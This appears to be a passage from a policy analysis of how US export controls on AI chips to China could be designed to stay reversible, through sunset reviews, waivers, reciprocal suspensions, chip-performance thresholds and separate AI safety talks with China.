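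Supporters of tight controls worry that if Beijing believes a control will lapse, it can wait, and allies will hedge by keeping their Chinese customers ready for that day. This objection is strongest when the expiry date is most believable, which is also when the date does most to preserve flexibility. But waiting is better for Washington than some alternatives, because a Chinese company that waits 18 months for Nvidia chips is not spending those months moving its software to Huawei's. Allies are a harder problem, since a Dutch or Japanese firm that expects the controls to end has a reason to comply as little as it can. Giving all the allied controls the same end date would at least stop each government from trying to be the first to drop its controls.

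Congress could also tie the end of a control to a condition, such as China admitting inspectors to its largest data centres. Beijing would then gain nothing by waiting. However, somebody would have to judge whether China had met the condition, and legislators who never wanted the control to end would dispute that judgment.

### Reviews that a control has to pass

A required review makes officials justify a control again after a set time. American anti-dumping law has the strictest version. Anti-dumping duties are extra tariffs on goods that foreign firms sell in the United States at unfairly low prices, and countervailing duties offset foreign subsidies. According to *Sunset Reviews* from the US International Trade Commission (USITC), both end after five years unless the Commerce Department finds that the dumping or subsidy would probably continue or recur, and the USITC finds that the harm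 to American industry would probably continue or recur too.

Most duties stay in place, even though the law favours ending them. In 2010 the Commerce Department put duties on Chinese steel strand, used to reinforce concrete. It continued them in 2015 and 2021, and USITC opened another review in 2026. In November 2026 USITC voted to keep duties on steel grating from China (USITC, 2026).

USITC's *Five-Year ("Sunset") Review Status* (2009) counts 712 reviews begun between July 1998 and August 2009. The Commerce Department ended the duties in 130 of them (18%), which it generally does when no American producer asks to keep them. The share was 25% in the first round, which covered many old duties, and 11% in the regular reviews that began in 2000. The Commission ended others, though in recent years it has kept most of those it examined. Reviews are therefore fairly good at removing duties that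 nobody defends. The satellite law of 1999 and Jackson–Vanik, which lasted mainly through inertia, might have ended sooner under similar reviews. Reviews would do less against a control that an industry supports, since a single request from a beneficiary was enough to keep the Section 301 tariffs in place.

The question reviewers must answer also matters. Asking whether harm would recur favours keeping the duty, because nobody can observe what would happen without it while it is in force. Asking whether selling China better chips could harm national security has the same flaw, and the answer will nearly always be yes. It would be fairer for reviewers to ask whether the control still delays China by enough to justify its drawbacks, including any agreement it prevents, and to use signposts that officials had chosen in advance.

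US export law has had one such test since 1969. Officials must consider "foreign availability", meaning whether the buyer can get a comparable product from a non-American source in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. In 2015 BIS dropped its national security controls on a type of chip-etching machine after SEMI, an industry association, showed that AMEC, a Shanghai company, was making comparable ones. But by the time a control fails this test, China no longer needs the American product, so Washington can't get anything in return for lifting the control.

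The SAFE CHIPS Act, which a bipartisan group of senators introduced in December 2025, has a weaker form of review. It would keep the limits on chip sales to China fixed for 30 months. After that, the Jerusalem Post reports, the Commerce Department would have to brief Congress a month before any change took effect. Officials could then loosen the rules without a vote, but they would not have to reconsider them.

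### Presidential waivers

A waiver lets the president set aside a statutory ban in particular cases, usually after telling Congress why. Statutes are hard to repeal, and waivers help with that problem. Congress has often attached them to its strictest bans. Khawam notes that the law against selling arms to state sponsors of terrorism lets the president approve a sale after finding it "essential to the national security interests" of the United States and notifying Congress.

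Presidents do use waivers, sometimes for decades. The Helms–Burton Act of 1996 lets Americans sue companies that profit from property Cuba confiscated. Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama suspended that part of the law every six months, and so did Donald Trump until 2019, when he let the lawsuits begin. The waiver let the United States avoid a quarrel with its allies for 23 years without repealing the law, but it also let Trump end the arrangement without a vote in Congress.

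The main objection is that a president can trade a waiver for something unrelated to the waiver's purpose. Trump has already traded chip rules for revenue and rare earths. Democrats pressed him over export controls as he met Xi in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

Congress could limit what a waiver can be used for. It might let the president license a fixed number of banned chips only in return for a written Chinese commitment on AI safety that American officials can check, and only after sending Congress the text. A president could still stretch the definition of a safety commitment, but would have to do so in public. A ban with no waiver would prevent a bad deal over soybeans, but it would also rule out a good deal on inspections.

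### Suspension in exchange for a matching step

Two governments can also suspend their measures together for a set period, leaving the rules on the books. This addresses mistrust, since each side can restore its own rule if the other cheats. The United States suspended its affiliates rule in exchange for China suspending its rare earth controls, and the arrangement held through a year of other quarrels, though it has not led to a settlement.

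In an interim agreement in November 2013, Iran promised to stop enriching uranium above 5% for six months. In return, the United States and its partners eased some sanctions and released $4.2 billion of Iran's frozen oil money in instalments. The two sides extended the arrangement until July 2015, when they reached a full agreement. Trump withdrew the United States from that agreement in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to it. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year and then began to exceed them.

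Beijing therefore has good reason to discount a promise that the next administration can undo. How much this matters depends on when each side makes its concessions. Suppose China gives up something worth 30 at the start in return for access to chips worth 10 a year. If it sees a 25% chance each year that Washington will cancel, the access is worth 40 on average and China accepts. If it puts the chance at 40%, the access is worth only 25 and China refuses. Now suppose China instead gives up 5 a year, for instance by admitting inspectors, and stops when the chips stop. It gains 5 in every year the deal lasts, so it can accept the deal however likely it thinks cancellation is.

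Washington has the reverse problem, because it cannot take back a chip it has delivered. Rented compute suits this kind of exchange better, since American cloud companies could let approved Chinese developers use chips in data centres outside China and cut them off within a day if inspections ended. Beijing would value the offer less because it could be withdrawn so quickly. Faisal reports that the chip provisions in the defence bill include language against Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips overseas, so Congress may also be about to restrict the concession that is easiest to withdraw.

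### Technical thresholds

A narrow threshold limits a control to the few products that matter most, so fewer foreign buyers have a reason to look for replacements and fewer domestic firms come to depend on the control. The threshold also needs regular adjustment because chips improve.

The United States repeatedly loosened its control on computer exports to China, at a time when Congress was tightening the one on satellites. From 1996 an American firm needed a licence to sell a civilian buyer in China a computer that could do more than 7,000 million theoretical operations a second. Ordinary business machines soon reached that speed, and Presidents Clinton, a Democrat, and Bush, a Republican, raised the limit several times, to 190,000 million by 2002. Congress slowed the increases in 1997 by requiring six months' notice of each one, but cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

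A fixed threshold gets stricter as chips improve. BIS's 2022 limit of 4,800 was about 30% of the H100's score, but it is less than 8% of the score of a chip four times as powerful. The House committee's version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would add to this effect because it would ban new chips comparable to the H200 but not the H200 itself. Once Nvidia stopped making the H200, the partial ban would become nearly complete without another vote.

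BIS could instead set the limit as a percentage of the best chip on sale in the United States. Its January 2026 rule on the H200 already limits quantities this way, capping shipments to China at half of each chip's American sales. A relative limit keeps the gap between the countries roughly constant, which suits people who want the United States to stay ahead. Those who fear that any government could lose control of a model trained on enough compute would want an absolute limit that also applies in the United States.

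### Keeping AI talks apart from trade

The simplest way to separate the AI dialogue from the trade talks would be to give it its own staff, budget and calendar, so that the two governments could still meet about a dangerous model during a tariff dispute. The Center for American Progress made a similar suggestion before the September summit, urging both sides not to spend the talks on chip controls and American complaints that Chinese companies copy American models.

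It proposed five results: an emergency line for AI; a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", as opposed to commercial competition; a working group on slowing development; a commitment to publish research on keeping AI under control; and a joint statement by the presidents. The summit produced the emergency line and a regular dialogue somewhat like the proposed working group. The lack of a shared definition may matter most, because without one either government can call almost any complaint a safety issue.

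The unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University have continued through two trade wars, but a better model for governments is the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies on avoiding incidents at sea. Naval officers ran it and met every year, with little publicity, to review recent incidents. They kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. The officers had the authority to change their own ships' behaviour. Asia Society finds that the AI talks lack this kind of authority, and warns that without capable agencies, support from the two presidents will produce "a channel rather than a process".

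Keeping AI talks separate from other disputes does not always protect them. China, for example, broke off climate talks over Taiwan. Separate talks also give Washington less to offer, because Beijing may see no reason to admit inspectors if chip controls are not up for negotiation. It is probably sensible to shield routine work, such as warnings and meetings between testers, from these disputes and leave the presidents free to trade a control for a verified limit.

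Sharing research into how models work internally could help a rival, as could sharing tests for dangerous abilities. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that such research has sometimes led to more efficient designs, which help developers who are short of chips. This weakens the Center for American Progress's argument that the United States should publish safety research even if China does not. The argument still holds for methods of containing a misbehaving model, which make Chinese models safer without making them much more capable.

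### RAND's proposals

RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, published two papers on keeping options open in the spring of 2026. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) start from the danger of an all-out race to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most tasks. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against Chinese military AI, so that leaders still have choices however the technology develops. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it.

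The strategy would make loosening a control less dangerous, though it loosens none by itself. A government that can withstand an attack by AI-equipped forces loses less if lifting a control turns out to be a mistake. The strategy might therefore appeal even to people who distrust Beijing.

The second paper deals more directly with how to design cooperation. It assumes that keeping the option of future engagement with China serves American interests, and it offers five lines of effort for contingency planning, according to Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), a summary on a public discussion site. Such planning addresses the slow start of past talks, because officials with a draft inspection procedure ready could act on a change of mood in either capital before it passed.

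In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. This is an alternative to a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, under which rivals would sabotage any attempt at AI dominance. Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for promises to be enough, and relies mainly on resilience. His plan assumes that advanced AI will arrive in many small steps. If one country could gain a decisive lead within months, its rival would have much less reason to keep the pledge, and staying resilient would be harder.

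Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for the United States to extend its lead over China and also create "option value for international cooperation". These aims conflict if the lead comes from laws that no president can lift. The recommendation to develop verification technology avoids the conflict, because inspectors will need it whichever country is ahead.

### What China could do in return

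Most of these devices have a Chinese counterpart, and American officials could observe some of them without inspectors.

| American step | Chinese counterpart | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| End date on a chip ban | End date on the rare earth licensing rules | Published rules |
| Published standard for licences | Published purchasing rules in place of unwritten guidance | Published rules and company orders |
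| Licences for a fixed number of H200s | Import permits for the same number | Customs and company accounts |
| Compute for rent to approved developers | Inspectors in those developers' data centres | Inspection reports |
| A technical agency to run the AI talks | A counterpart with authority over Chinese developers | Who attends, and whether warnings lead to action |

The third step would be the easiest to try, because Washington has already approved far more H200 chips than Beijing has let in. If Chinese officials admitted a fixed number on a published schedule, they would show that reopening trade is possible, at some cost to Huawei.

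Unlike an American president, Xi does not face an election that might bring in an opponent. Chinese promises are still hard to rely on, because no court or legislature can stop the Communist Party from changing its mind. American negotiators would therefore do better with steps they can see than with pledges about future policy.

The Chinese government reviews each five-year plan about halfway through, and it reported its last review to the legislature in December 2023. The review of the current plan should fall in 2028, the same year an 18-month American chip ban would end. Before then, each government could tell the other what it would need to see to relax its own policy at that point.
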